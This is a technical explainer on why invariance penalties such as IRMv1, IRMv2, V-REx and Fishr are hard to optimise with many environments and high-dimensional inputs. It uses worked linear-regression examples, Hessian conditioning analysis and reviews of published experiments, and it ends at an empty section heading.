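# Why invariance penalties become hard to optimise with many environments and high-dimensional inputs

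## What an invariance penalty is and what "hard to optimise" can mean

An invariance penalty is a term in a model's training loss that grows when the model relies on relationships that hold in some of the training data but not in the rest. It is meant to make the model work under conditions that were absent from training. Computing the penalty requires training data from several environments, which are datasets collected under different conditions (for example, in different hospitals or countries, or with different types of camera). Below, $E$ is the number of environments and $n_e$ is the number of examples from environment $e$.

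The best-known invariance penalty comes from invariant risk minimisation (IRM), introduced in 2019. Lopez-Paz (2026), one of its inventors, concedes in *Against All Likelihood* that the evidence for IRM's advantage over ordinary training was limited, and describes the underlying problem as non-convex and computationally hard. "Hard to optimise" can refer to several different difficulties, and solving one does not solve the others.

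### Cows, camels and the shortcut

In the standard example, a network learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the network learns the landscape and then fails on a cow on a beach. The animal's shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same in every environment. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes between environments. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine two countries, one where 80% of the cow pictures show pasture and one where 90% do. That ten-point difference is the evidence that the background is unreliable, and shuffling the two sets together discards it.

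Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), does this shuffling and minimises the average loss on the pooled data. Lopez-Paz suggests that a network trained with ERM quickly learns a simple pattern that classifies most examples correctly (green means cow) and memorises the few that contradict it. Training error reaches zero, and the loss does not penalise the network for using the shortcut.

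A small regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how much a predictor can reduce its training error by relying on an input that doesn't cause the label. An input $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The label $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise, also of variance $\sigma^2$, and a second input $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1, so $X_1$ is a cause of the label and $X_2$ is an effect. There are two training environments, with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. If they are equally large, least squares on the pooled data puts a weight of 1/16 on $X_1$ and 15/16 on $X_2$, and its mean squared error is a little under 1 in both environments. The invariant rule, which puts weight 1 on $X_1$ and 0 on $X_2$, has errors of 10 and 20, more than ten times as large. But at $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ the least-squares rule has an error of 0.88, against 0.1 for the invariant rule, and if somebody sets $X_2$ to a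 million, its predictions are off by more than 900,000.

### From IRM to IRMv1

IRM splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a final classifier $w$ on top of it (the word also covers the last layer of a regression). Write $R^e$ for the loss in environment $e$. Then IRM is the problem

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

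A pair that satisfies the constraint is an invariant predictor, meaning that the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. The problem is bilevel, with one optimisation nested inside another. Checking a candidate $\Phi$ takes $E$ inner optimisations, and improving $\Phi$ requires knowing how all their solutions change with $\Phi$.

Arjovsky and colleagues got rid of the nesting in a few steps. They began by replacing the constraint with a penalty, multiplied by a penalty weight $\lambda$. For least squares the inner optimum $w_e$ has a closed form, so the obvious penalty is the squared distance between $w$ and $w_e$. This turns out to be a bad choice. Suppose that the representation multiplies $X_2$ by a factor $c$. As $c$ shrinks, $w_e$ compensates with an ever larger weight on that coordinate, and the penalty jumps at $c = 0$, which is exactly the point that the optimiser should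 find. The closed form contains a matrix inverse, and undoing the inversion removes the jump. The new penalty,

$$\big\| \mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\, w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y] \big\|^2,$$

is a polynomial, and it is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal in the environment.

One loophole remained. Shrink $\Phi$ by some factor, enlarge $w$ by the same factor, and every prediction stays the same while the penalty goes to zero. The remedy was to fix $w$ once and for all. For linear models a single number, fixed at 1, is enough: a weight vector $v$ splits into a representation and a simultaneously optimal linear classifier if and only if $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$ in every environment. With $w$ out of the way, $\Phi$ is the whole predictor, and the same idea carries over to other convex losses. The result is IRMv1:

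$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2.$$

The IRMv1 penalty multiplies the model's output by a dummy scale of 1 and measures how fast the loss in each environment would change if that scale changed. This is a much weaker requirement than IRM's, because it checks only that no rescaling beats $w$ on the representation, while IRM requires that no classifier of any kind does.

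### The penalty in linear regression

For linear regression one can write the IRMv1 penalty out in full. Let $v$ be the weights, $\Sigma_e = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ the second-moment matrix of the inputs in environment $e$, and $b_e = \mathbb{E}[xy]$ their covariance with the label (taking means as zero). With the dummy scale in place, the squared loss is

$$R^e(w v) = w^2\, v^\top \Sigma_e v - 2w\, v^\top b_e + \mathbb{E}[y^2].$$

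Its derivative with respect to $w$, at $w = 1$, is $2(v^\top \Sigma_e v - v^\top b_e)$. The penalty is the square of that:

$$P_e(v) = 4\,\big(v^\top \Sigma_e v - v^\top b_e\big)^2.$$

The bracket is quadratic in $v$, so the penalty is quartic. It is zero at $v = 0$, because rescaling a model that always predicts zero does not change its loss. The penalty is also non-convex. For example, with one input and $\Sigma_e = b_e = 1$, it is $4v^2(v-1)^2$, which is zero at $v = 0$ and $v = 1$ but rises to 0.25 halfway between them. A convex function cannot rise between two of its minima.

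This hump can trap an optimiser. Adding the ordinary loss $(v-1)^2$ to the penalty creates a second local minimum near zero once $\lambda$ exceeds 2. At $\lambda = 100$ this minimum is at about $v = 0.0025$, and gradient descent that starts from zero with small steps stops there, far from the correct value of 1.

With more inputs, the zero set of each environment's penalty is an ellipsoid through the origin. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the intersection of these ellipsoids consists of several disconnected pieces, one of which contains $v = 0$, so the outcome depends on the starting point. In the regression with $X_1$ and $X_2$, the two ellipses meet at exactly two points, the useless predictor $(0,0)$ and the invariant one $(1,0)$. The two penalties at the ERM solution add up to only 0.69, while moving to the invariant predictor adds about 28 to the loss, so $\lambda$ has to exceed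 41 before the invariant predictor beats the ERM solution on the training objective. Large penalty weights are therefore often necessary, and they make optimisation harder. The difficulty also depends on how unevenly the penalty curves in different directions, which its condition number measures.

### Other penalties

V-REx, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), penalises the variance of the losses across environments:

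$$\beta\, \mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(\theta), \dots, R^E(\theta)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. A classifier that looks at the grass does better where 90% of the cows stand on it than where 80% do, and V-REx charges for the difference. It also charges for differences that have nothing to do with shortcuts. In the regression above the invariant predictor has losses of 10 and 20 because one environment is simply noisier, and V-REx penalises it for that.

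IGA (inter-environment gradient alignment) compares gradients instead of losses. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, define its penalty as

$$\lambda\, \mathrm{trace}\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(\nabla_\theta R^e(\theta)\big),$$

the average squared distance between one environment's gradient and the mean gradient. A zero of this penalty need not be the invariant predictor itself. In their own linear example the right weight on the causal input is 1, and the penalty vanishes at 2. The method gets back to 1 because it evaluates the loss after one further gradient step, with a suitable step size.

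Fishr goes one level deeper and matches the spread of the gradients within each environment. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, take the gradient of every single example, compute the variance $u_e$ of each gradient component within environment $e$, and penalise

$$\frac{1}{E}\sum_e \| u_e - \bar u \|^2,$$

with $\bar u$ the mean of the $u_e$. To save memory, they often do this for the final classifier's weights only.

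AND-mask, from *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020), is an update rule, not a penalty. The optimiser changes a parameter only when the sign of its gradient agrees across a set share of the environments, called the threshold. *SAND-mask* (2021) warns that this creates dead zones in the loss, and that choosing the threshold means trading them off against the benefits of masking. Having many environments could make this worse. If the signs were independent coin tosses and the rule required full agreement, a parameter would move on average in one step out of two with two environments, and in one out of 512 with ten.

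### Four ways to end up with a model that is not invariant

A model trained with one of these penalties may still classify the cow on the beach as a camel, for several reasons. The optimiser may not have reached a minimum, or its gradient estimates may have been too noisy. It may have reached a minimum that isn't invariant. Or the environments may not determine the invariant predictor.

Three measurements help distinguish these: the penalty on a large fresh sample, the distance from an oracle, and the test error after shuffling the spurious features among the test examples. An oracle is a reference model trained on data with the spurious features removed or randomised. Shuffling gives every cow a random background but keeps its shape.

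The oracle matters because the best achievable score can be far below 100%. Coloured MNIST is a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in training but misleads at test time. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports test accuracies on this dataset of 73.0% for a greyscale oracle, 68.7% for V-REx, 66.9% for IRM and 17.1% for ERM. The penalised runs reused settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had picked by looking at test performance, so the gap to the oracle would probably be wider if the settings had been chosen without it. When the true weights are known, as in synthetic regressions, the distance can be the squared error in the weights.

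An optimiser can stop short of the best solution even in tiny problems. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, studied IRMv1 with two binary inputs and found that typical algorithms sometimes ended in local minima, so they enumerated the stationary points instead. The best check is to compute the full training objective, including the penalty, for both the oracle and the trained model. If the oracle's value is lower, the optimiser missed a better point. A high penalty on fresh data also suggests that the optimiser stopped short, but a low penalty is little evidence that it succeeded, because a model stuck near $v = 0$ has almost no penalty. Such a model also passes the shuffling test, since it ignores the spurious features along with everything else, but its distance from the oracle reveals the failure.

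Training on mini-batches adds noise because the penalty is the square of an average, which each batch estimates only roughly. Squaring the estimate biases the penalty upward by the estimate's variance. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this bias by multiplying the gradients from two independent mini-batches, but the product is still noisy. Koyama and Yamaguchi report that they trained IGA on full batches and could not get a good invariant predictor with smaller ones, which kept them from using datasets like CIFAR10 or ImageNet. Noise typically shows up as a penalty that is low on the training batches but high on a large fresh sample. It can also keep the training penalty high, which looks the same as a stuck optimiser. Rerunning with a larger batch and nothing else changed can distinguish the two.

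Full batches don't remove the noise in the dataset itself. To mimic sampling error, Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the exact linear form of IRM finds an invariant predictor and shifted their probabilities by at most half a percentage point. After the shift, only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfied the exact constraint. IRMv1 with a moderate $\lambda$ can tolerate such errors, so raising $\lambda$ without collecting more data may do harm.

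The most awkward case is a minimum that the optimiser finds perfectly well and that isn't invariant. Kamath and colleagues give an example with a label of ±1. The input $X_1$ agrees with the label 90% of the time everywhere, and $X_2$ agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The invariant predictor outputs 0.8 times $X_1$. For the squared loss, the IRMv1 condition on a predictor $\varphi$ is

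$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\varphi(X) - Y)\,\varphi(X)\big] = 0,$$

and another predictor satisfies it too: about 0.96 times $X_1$ when the two inputs agree, and 0.29 times $X_1$ when they don't. Its training loss is lower, so IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ selects it. In a test environment where $X_2$ agrees with the label only 10% of the time, its loss is 0.38, against 0.18 for the invariant predictor and 0.28 for ERM. Better optimisation makes things worse here.

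More environments of the same kind would not rule this predictor out. The condition is linear in the reliability of $X_2$, so a predictor that satisfies it in two environments satisfies it in all of them. The penalty therefore stays at zero on new data, even from unseen environments, and the oracle has a higher training objective than this predictor. Shuffling $X_2$ exposes the problem, raising the loss from about 0.16 to 0.25. Accuracy would not change, because the sign of the prediction always follows $X_1$.

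The remaining possibility is that the training environments do not contain enough information to identify the invariant predictor. With a single environment, the ordinary least-squares solution has zero penalty even if it uses spurious features, because the gradient of the loss is zero there. Splitting one dataset randomly in two does not help, since both halves follow the same distribution. The same problem can occur less visibly when the environments differ but are too few for the number of spurious dimensions. The penalty is then low on fresh data from the training environments, and shuffling the spurious features raises the error, as in the example with two binary inputs. Measuring the penalty in a new environment can distinguish the two cases. It stays at zero for the false solution of IRMv1, but is usually clearly above zero for a predictor fitted to too few environments. If there are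 too few environments, the remedy is to add more, or more varied ones, because changing the optimiser or batch size will not solve the problem.

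## A two-variable regression with a badly conditioned penalty

The regression in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$ has only two weights, so one can work out by hand how strongly the IRMv1 penalty pushes the spurious weight towards zero. The push is very weak. In an environment with variance $\sigma^2$ the second moments are

$$\Sigma_e = \begin{pmatrix}\sigma^2 & \sigma^2\\ \sigma^2 & 2\sigma^2+1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[xy] = \begin{pmatrix}\sigma^2\\ 2\sigma^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

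Least squares in that environment puts a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$. Both weights change with $\sigma^2$, whereas a regression on $X_1$ alone gives a weight of 1 in every environment.

### Why the distance penalty jumps

Arjovsky and colleagues used this example to reject the squared distance between $w$ and the environment's own optimum $w_e$ as a penalty. Take the representation $(X_1, cX_2)$ and the classifier $w = (1,0)$. The predictions equal $X_1$ whatever $c$ is, so only the representation is at issue. The best classifier in the environment has to undo the factor $c$:

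$$w_e = \left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2+1},\ \frac{\sigma^2}{c\,(\sigma^2+1)}\right), \qquad \|w-w_e\|^2 = \left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\right)^2\left(1+\frac{1}{c^2}\right).$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the penalty is 0.5 at $c = 1$ and about 2,500 at $c = 0.01$. At $c = 0$ the second feature is gone, the best weight on $X_1$ is 1, and the penalty is zero. An optimiser that shrinks $c$ towards this solution therefore meets a penalty that rises ever more steeply and drops to zero only at $c = 0$. Arjovsky and colleagues add that the penalty approaches zero for large $c$, but by the formula it levels off at 0.25. Either way, increasing $c$ lowers the penalty, which gives the optimiser an incentive to move away from the solution.

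The trouble comes from the matrix inverse in $w_e = G_e^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, where $G_e = \mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]$ is the Gramian, the matrix of second moments of the representation's features. Multiplying the difference $w - w_e$ by $G_e$ cancels the inverse:

$$G_e w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y] = \begin{pmatrix}\sigma^2\\ c\sigma^2\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}\sigma^2\\ 2c\sigma^2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\ -c\sigma^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

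The squared length is $c^2\sigma^4$, a parabola with its minimum at $c = 0$. IRMv1 uses the same construction with a single dummy scale in place of the vector $w$. But the multiplication shrinks the discrepancy most in directions where the features vary least, so the penalty can be almost zero even when the classifier is far from optimal in those directions.

### Curvature at the invariant solution

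Near a minimum, the speed of gradient descent depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The step size has to be small enough for the steepest direction, which makes progress along the flattest direction slow. The number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the Hessian's condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest.

Take $\sigma^2 = 1$ and the invariant solution $v = (1,0)$. The Hessian of the ordinary loss is $2\Sigma_e$, with

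$$\Sigma_e = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $\Sigma_e$ are $2 \pm \sqrt2$, so the condition number is 5.8. With the best fixed step size, gradient descent on a quadratic with this Hessian reduces the error tenfold in about 7 steps.

For the penalty, write $h_e(v) = v^\top\Sigma_e v - v^\top\mathbb{E}[xy]$, so that $P_e = 4h_e^2$. The gradient of $h_e$ is $2\Sigma_e v - \mathbb{E}[xy]$, which at $(1,0)$ equals $(2,2) - (1,2) = (1,0)$. Since $h_e$ is zero there, the Hessian of the penalty reduces to

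$$8\,\nabla h_e \nabla h_e^\top = \begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

At a causal weight of 1 and a spurious weight of 0, the penalty has curvature in the causal weight but none in the spurious one. Moving the causal weight from 1 to 1.01 raises the penalty to 0.00041, while moving the spurious weight from 0 to 0.01 raises it to 0.00000036, over a thousand times less.

With $\lambda = 10{,}000$ the Hessian of the full objective is

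$$\begin{pmatrix}80{,}002 & 2\\ 2 & 6\end{pmatrix},$$

and its condition number is about 13,000. The same tenfold reduction now takes around 15,000 steps. The small curvature of 6 comes entirely from the ordinary loss, so raising $\lambda$ further makes the steep direction steeper and leaves the flat one as it was.

This matrix is almost diagonal, so an optimiser with a separate step size for each parameter, such as Adam, nearly removes the problem. This works only because the causal and the spurious input are separate coordinates. If the inputs are rotated by 45 degrees, so that each observed variable mixes the two, rescaling the coordinates hardly helps.

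### How slowly the spurious weight shrinks

The flat direction also affects where the minimum lies. Fix the causal weight at 1 and let $b$ be the weight on $X_2$ (a number, not the vector $b_e$ of covariances). On this slice, $v = (1,b)$, the linear terms in $h_e$ cancel and leave $h_e = (2\sigma^2+1)b^2$. The penalty is therefore

$$P_e = 4b^4(2\sigma^2+1)^2,$$

while the risk is $\sigma^2 - 2\sigma^2 b + (2\sigma^2+1)b^2$, which falls linearly as $b$ leaves zero. A linear gain always beats a quartic cost for small enough $b$, so no finite $\lambda$ brings $b$ to zero. For $\sigma^2 = 1$ the minimum satisfies

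$$144\,\lambda b^3 + 6b = 2,$$

which gives $b \approx 0.049$ at $\lambda = 100$ and $b \approx 0.011$ at $\lambda = 10{,}000$. For large $\lambda$ the solution behaves like $0.24\,\lambda^{-1/3}$. Halving the spurious weight takes an eightfold increase in $\lambda$, and dividing it by ten takes a thousandfold increase.

This calculation holds the causal weight fixed, but real training does not. The difference matters a great deal with one environment, because the ellipse on which the penalty is zero passes through both the ordinary least-squares solution $(1/2, 1/2)$ and $(1,0)$. An optimiser that can change both weights can move along the ellipse from one point to the other while the penalty stays at zero.

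With both training environments, $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$, that escape closes, but only just. Write $v = (1+a, b)$. Then

$$h_e = \sigma_e^2\, q + b^2, \qquad q = a + a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2.$$

By lowering the causal weight slightly, the optimiser can choose $q$ so that $\sigma_e^2 q$ cancels most of $b^2$. It cannot cancel $b^2$ in both environments at once, since $\sigma_e^2$ differs. For the best choice of $q$ the two penalties add up to

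$$4b^4\,\frac{(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)^2}{\sigma_1^4+\sigma_2^4} = 0.8\,b^4,$$

compared with about $8{,}500\,b^4$ when the causal weight stays at 1. So the cube-root law survives in the full problem, with a far worse constant. At $\lambda = 10{,}000$ the minimum has a spurious weight of 0.115, and at $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$ it still has 0.026. If somebody sets $X_2$ to a million, the first of these predictors is off by about 115,000.

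Bringing the environments closer together weakens the penalty further. With variances of 10 and 11, the coefficient drops from 0.8 to 0.018, and the spurious weight at a given large $\lambda$ is about 3.1 times as large.

The Hessian's condition number at the minimum is roughly 50,000 for $\lambda = 10{,}000$ and grows like $\lambda^{2/3}$ for large $\lambda$, so each tenfold cut in the spurious weight makes it about a hundred times larger. People who train neural networks with IRMv1 often start with a small $\lambda$ and raise it later, which postpones the poor conditioning without changing the final objective.

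### The flatness is special to this example

The quartic penalty is an accident of the chosen variances. If $X_1$ has variance $p$ and the noise in $Y$ has variance $s$, the gradient of $h_e$ at the invariant solution is

$$\nabla h_e = (p,\ p-s).$$

The second component is zero only when signal and noise have equal variance. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, both variances equal $\sigma^2$ in every environment, so the two gradients are parallel and the penalty does not curve along the $X_2$ axis.

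The penalty becomes well conditioned if the variance of $X_1$ stays at 10 in both environments and only the noise differs, at 10 and 20. The gradients are then $(10, 0)$ and $(10, -10)$, which point in different directions. The Hessian of the summed penalty has a condition number of 6.9, and the minimum near the invariant solution has a spurious weight of about $0.15/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 10{,}000$ that is 0.000015, compared with 0.115 before. The number of environments and the size of the change in noise are the same as before, but the ratio of signal to noise now differs between the environments.

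The dependence on gradient directions is general, but the $\lambda^{-1/3}$ rate is not a general property of IRMv1.

### Each environment adds one direction

In any linear regression, wherever the IRMv1 penalty is zero in all environments, its Hessian is

$$8\sum_{e=1}^{E} \nabla h_e \nabla h_e^\top, \qquad \nabla h_e = 2\Sigma_e v - \mathbb{E}[xy].$$

Each term has rank at most one, since it contains a single vector multiplied by its own transpose. The sum therefore has rank at most $E$. With $d$ input dimensions and $E < d$, at least $d - E$ directions are flat to second order. For example, ten environments and a thousand input dimensions leave at least 990 such directions.

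The argument carries over to neural networks. The penalty is still a sum of $E$ squared numbers, one derivative with respect to the dummy scale per environment, so where it is zero, its Hessian with respect to the network's parameters has rank at most $E$. Much of this flatness is harmless, because many parameter changes do not affect the network's predictions. But some of the flat directions may change how the network uses spurious features, and the penalty has zero curvature in those directions.

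When $E < d$, the penalty is usually zero for a continuous set of predictors, so it is exactly flat along that set. Arjovsky and colleagues describe this geometrically, with each environment contributing one surface and removing one degree of freedom from the solutions. The choice among the remaining solutions then depends on the ordinary loss, which is lower for predictors that use spurious features. When $E \geq d$ and the gradients are linearly independent, the penalty curves in every direction, and the remaining difficulty is that it curves much less in some directions than in others.

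Similar environments make the penalty curve very unevenly. In the modified example, where $X_1$ has variance 10, changing the noise variances from 10 and 20 to 10 and 11 raises the penalty's condition number from 6.9 to about 400. Adding intermediate environments does not help. With a hundred environments whose noise variances are spread evenly between 10 and 11, the condition number is about 1,200, because most of them are closer together than the two at 10 and 11. Similarly, in higher dimensions, if all the gradients are a common vector plus small deviations, the largest eigenvalue reflects the common vector and the others reflect only the deviations. Adding more environments of that kind scales all the eigenvalues up together and leaves their ratio unchanged.

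The rank count is also purely local, so another solution may exist elsewhere even if the penalty curves in every direction around the first. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance carries over from the training environments to all others under a stricter condition, which requires more than $d - r + d/r$ environments in general position, where $r$ is the rank of the representation. With $d = 100$, the condition requires more than 199 environments at rank 1 and more than 52 at rank 50.

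Arjovsky and colleagues got good results in their own experiments with far fewer environments. They extended the two-variable regression to ten causal and ten non-causal inputs, with only three training environments, and ran eight variants, some with hidden confounders and some with the inputs mixed by an orthogonal matrix. IRM recovered the causal weights more accurately than ERM in all eight, usually by orders of magnitude. With twenty dimensions and three environments, a penalty with a single dummy scale would have at least 17 flat directions, so something else must have helped. They suggest that in such problems the expected label given the features cannot match across even two environments unless the representation captures the causal features. This is plausible for their data, but it is a belief about the problems rather than a proved property of the penalty.

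### Products of parameters

In a neural network, the effective weight on a feature is a product of parameters from several layers, which changes the order of the penalty. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, study the simplest case, a weight $\beta = u\theta$ built from two parameters. They classify penalties by their lowest-order term in $u$ and $\theta$. If that term is quadratic, the penalty can remove a shortcut completely at a finite penalty weight. They place IRMv1 among the quartic penalties, which only shrink the shortcut.

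In their reference model with a quartic penalty, the remaining shortcut weight is

$$|\beta^\star| = \frac{\big[\,|a|-\mu\,\big]_+}{m+\lambda\gamma},$$

where $a$ is the strength of the shortcut's signal, $\mu$ the weight decay, $m$ the curvature of the ordinary loss and $\gamma$ the shortcut's sensitivity to the environment. The bracket is zero if its content is negative. For large $\lambda$ this falls like $1/\lambda$, not like $\lambda^{-1/3}$, and the two results are consistent. A term that is quartic in $u$ and $\theta$ is only quadratic in their product, so this is the ordinary well-behaved case. The cube-root law needs a penalty that is quartic in the weight $\beta$ itself.

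IRMv1 also has sixth- and eighth-order terms, and the sixth-order term is negative. This produces the same hump as in the one-input example, where $4(q\beta^2 - c\beta)^2$ first rises and then falls as $\beta$ grows from zero (with $c$ the feature's covariance with the label and $q$ its second moment). Wang and colleagues predict that IRM may therefore respond non-monotonically to the penalty weight, with sharp drops at large weights, and they observed non-monotonic paths both in this bilinear model and in small ReLU networks. They also counted how many gradient steps a small disturbance takes to decay to a tenth of its size. The count closely matched the prediction from the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and for IRM it peaked as they varied the penalty weight. These are controlled problems with a few identifiable features, so the results are little guide to the size of the effect in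 an image classifier.

*Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) also suggests that IRM's penalty gives a weak signal. It proposes a penalty on differences between weighted losses and reports that, on average, this penalty reacts more strongly to violations of invariance than IRM's gradient-based penalty.

### IRMv2 and the eigenvalues of the Gramian

Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, trace the weakness of IRMv1 to the Gramian. For the squared loss, completing the square gives

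$$R^e(w^\top\Phi) = R^e(w_e^\top\Phi) + \big\|G_e^{1/2}(w-w_e)\big\|^2.$$

The last term is the extra loss in an environment from using the shared classifier instead of that environment's own. The method called IRMv2 uses this term as its penalty. The penalty contains the square root of the Gramian, which puts it halfway between the two earlier candidates. The distance penalty contains no Gramian, and the IRMv1 construction contains the full one.

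Call the two penalties $\rho_1$ (the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the full vector $w$, from which IRMv1 derives) and $\rho_2$ (IRMv2). Then

$$4\lambda_{\min}(G_e)\,\rho_2 \ \le\ \rho_1\ \le\ 4\lambda_{\max}(G_e)\,\rho_2,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. (The printed lemma omits the factor of 4, although their definition of $\rho_1$ requires it.) If the smallest eigenvalue is 0.0002, a classifier that costs an environment a full unit of extra loss may pay a gradient penalty of only 0.0008. With a well-conditioned Gramian the two penalties differ by little more than a constant factor.

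For the features $(X_1, cX_2)$ the Gramian is

$$G_e = \begin{pmatrix}\sigma^2 & c\sigma^2\\ c\sigma^2 & c^2(2\sigma^2+1)\end{pmatrix},$$

with trace $T = \sigma^2 + c^2(2\sigma^2+1)$ and determinant $D = c^2\sigma^2(\sigma^2+1)$. The condition number follows from these two numbers:

$$\kappa = \frac{\big(T+\sqrt{T^2-4D}\,\big)^2}{4D}.$$

The last formula in the paper's own derivation appears to have a wrong prefactor, $1/(2(\sigma^2+1))$ where the determinant gives $1/(4\sigma^2(\sigma^2+1))$. Its values are too large by a factor of $2\sigma^2$, which does not affect the conclusion that $\kappa$ goes to infinity both as $c$ goes to zero and as $c$ grows. For $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $w = (1,0)$, the correct values are:

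| $c$ | Condition number of $G_e$ | Distance $\lVert w-w_e\rVert^2$ | Gradient form $\lVert G_e(w-w_e)\rVert^2$ | IRMv2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 0 | infinite | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Gramian becomes worse conditioned as the representation improves, because suppressing the spurious feature means giving it almost no variance. Khezeli and colleagues show that the Gramian is also badly conditioned in a known Gaussian counterexample to IRMv1, where a non-invariant representation has a penalty close to zero.

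The last column of the table shows a problem with IRMv2. Its penalty is 0.5 for every nonzero $c$ and drops to zero at $c = 0$. Arjovsky and colleagues rejected the distance penalty because of the same discontinuity, although the IRMv2 penalty, unlike the distance penalty, does not rise as $c$ approaches zero. The jump remains in the actual algorithm, which recomputes $w$ at each step as the least-squares classifier on the pooled data instead of fixing it at $(1,0)$. As long as $c$ is not zero, both the pooled fit and each environment's own fit compensate for its value, so the whole objective is constant in $c$. The gradient with respect to $c$ is therefore zero, so the optimiser does not shrink $c$.

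The same holds for every invertible linear representation, so IRMv2 has something to optimise only if the representation is nonlinear or has fewer features than the input. The penalty is also small, totalling 0.0135 across the environments with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$ for any non-zero $c$. Dropping $X_2$ lowers the objective only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 2,080, compared with 41 for IRMv1.

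### What IRMv2 achieved in experiments

Khezeli and colleagues tested IRMv2 together with IRMv1A, a variant of IRMv1 that gives each environment the penalty weight $1/(\lambda_0 + \lambda_{\min}(G_e))$, so the weight is larger where the Gramian has a small eigenvalue. They first used small linear problems with five invariant features, five spurious features and three environments of 10,000 examples each.

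In the regression problem, a higher-dimensional version of the $X_1$, $Y$, $X_2$ chain, the correction reduced test error in the least noisy environment. IRMv2 had an error of 0.06 and IRMv1A 0.07, compared with 0.11 for IRMv1, 1.52 for ERM and 0.05 for the oracle. In the two noisier environments, IRMv1 had lower errors (12.5 and 22.2) than IRMv2 (13.2 and 23.5), and the oracle had 11.3 and 20.0. These differences between IRMv1 and IRMv2 are within about one standard deviation, so the results don't show that either method is better overall.

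The paper's main claim of success concerns a classification problem modelled on the cows and camels. IRMv2 had error rates of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.23 in the three environments, where most other methods stayed close to 0.43, 0.50 and 0.42. But the oracle's error rates were 0.42, 0.50 and 0.42. It guessed at random in the second environment, where IRMv2 got 65% right, so the oracle's training evidently failed. The result may still reflect something useful in IRMv2, but without a working oracle it is hard to tell what. In the third problem, IRMv2 was at chance, with error rates of 0.47 to 0.48, while IRMv1 had an error rate of 0.22 and the oracle 0.01.

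On four image datasets from DomainBed, a benchmark suite for generalisation to new environments, average accuracy was 77.0% for ERM, 76.8% for IRMv2, 75.4% for IRMv1 and 68.4% for IRMv1A. Settings were chosen using data from the training environments. IRMv1A did badly mainly on rotated digits, where it averaged 64.7%, with a standard error of 20 points, compared with 95.2% for IRMv1. Its adaptive weights may have been unstable there, since a very small eigenvalue produces a very large penalty weight unless $\lambda_0$ limits it.

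The most informative comparison is probably Coloured MNIST with the colours reversed at test time, because the spurious feature is known and the dataset tests most directly for reliance on a shortcut. When Khezeli and colleagues chose the settings by test performance, IRMv1 reached 63.3%, IRMv2 20.9% and ERM 12.4%. IRMv2 did much worse than IRMv1, even though its penalty has the better-conditioned formula. IRMv2 works only with the squared loss, while IRMv1 can use the usual classification losses, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the loss from that of the penalty.

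### The cost of inverting the Gramian

Each IRMv2 step solves one least-squares problem per environment and one for the pooled data. With $p$ features in the representation, building a Gramian from $n$ examples takes about $np^2$ multiplications, and solving the resulting system takes about $p^3/3$. Khezeli and colleagues give no running times, but these counts suggest that the time and memory required depend mostly on whether the method is applied to a network's features or to raw inputs. With 2,048 features, a common width in image networks, solving one system takes about 3 billion multiplications, comparable to what ResNet-50 needs to process a single image. For a linear model on raw 224-by-224-pixel colour images, $p$ is 150,528, and one Gramian in single precision fills about 90 gigabytes.

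In a network, the more serious obstacle is too little data. A Gramian estimated from $n$ examples has rank at most $n$, so with 32 examples per environment and 2,048 features it has no inverse. Each environment's best classifier can then usually fit its 32 examples perfectly, and the IRMv2 penalty becomes the shared classifier's entire training loss instead of a measure of invariance. Adding a small constant to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible, but the penalty then depends on that constant in the directions where the Gramian has almost no variance.

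## A Gaussian model that needs more environments than spurious dimensions

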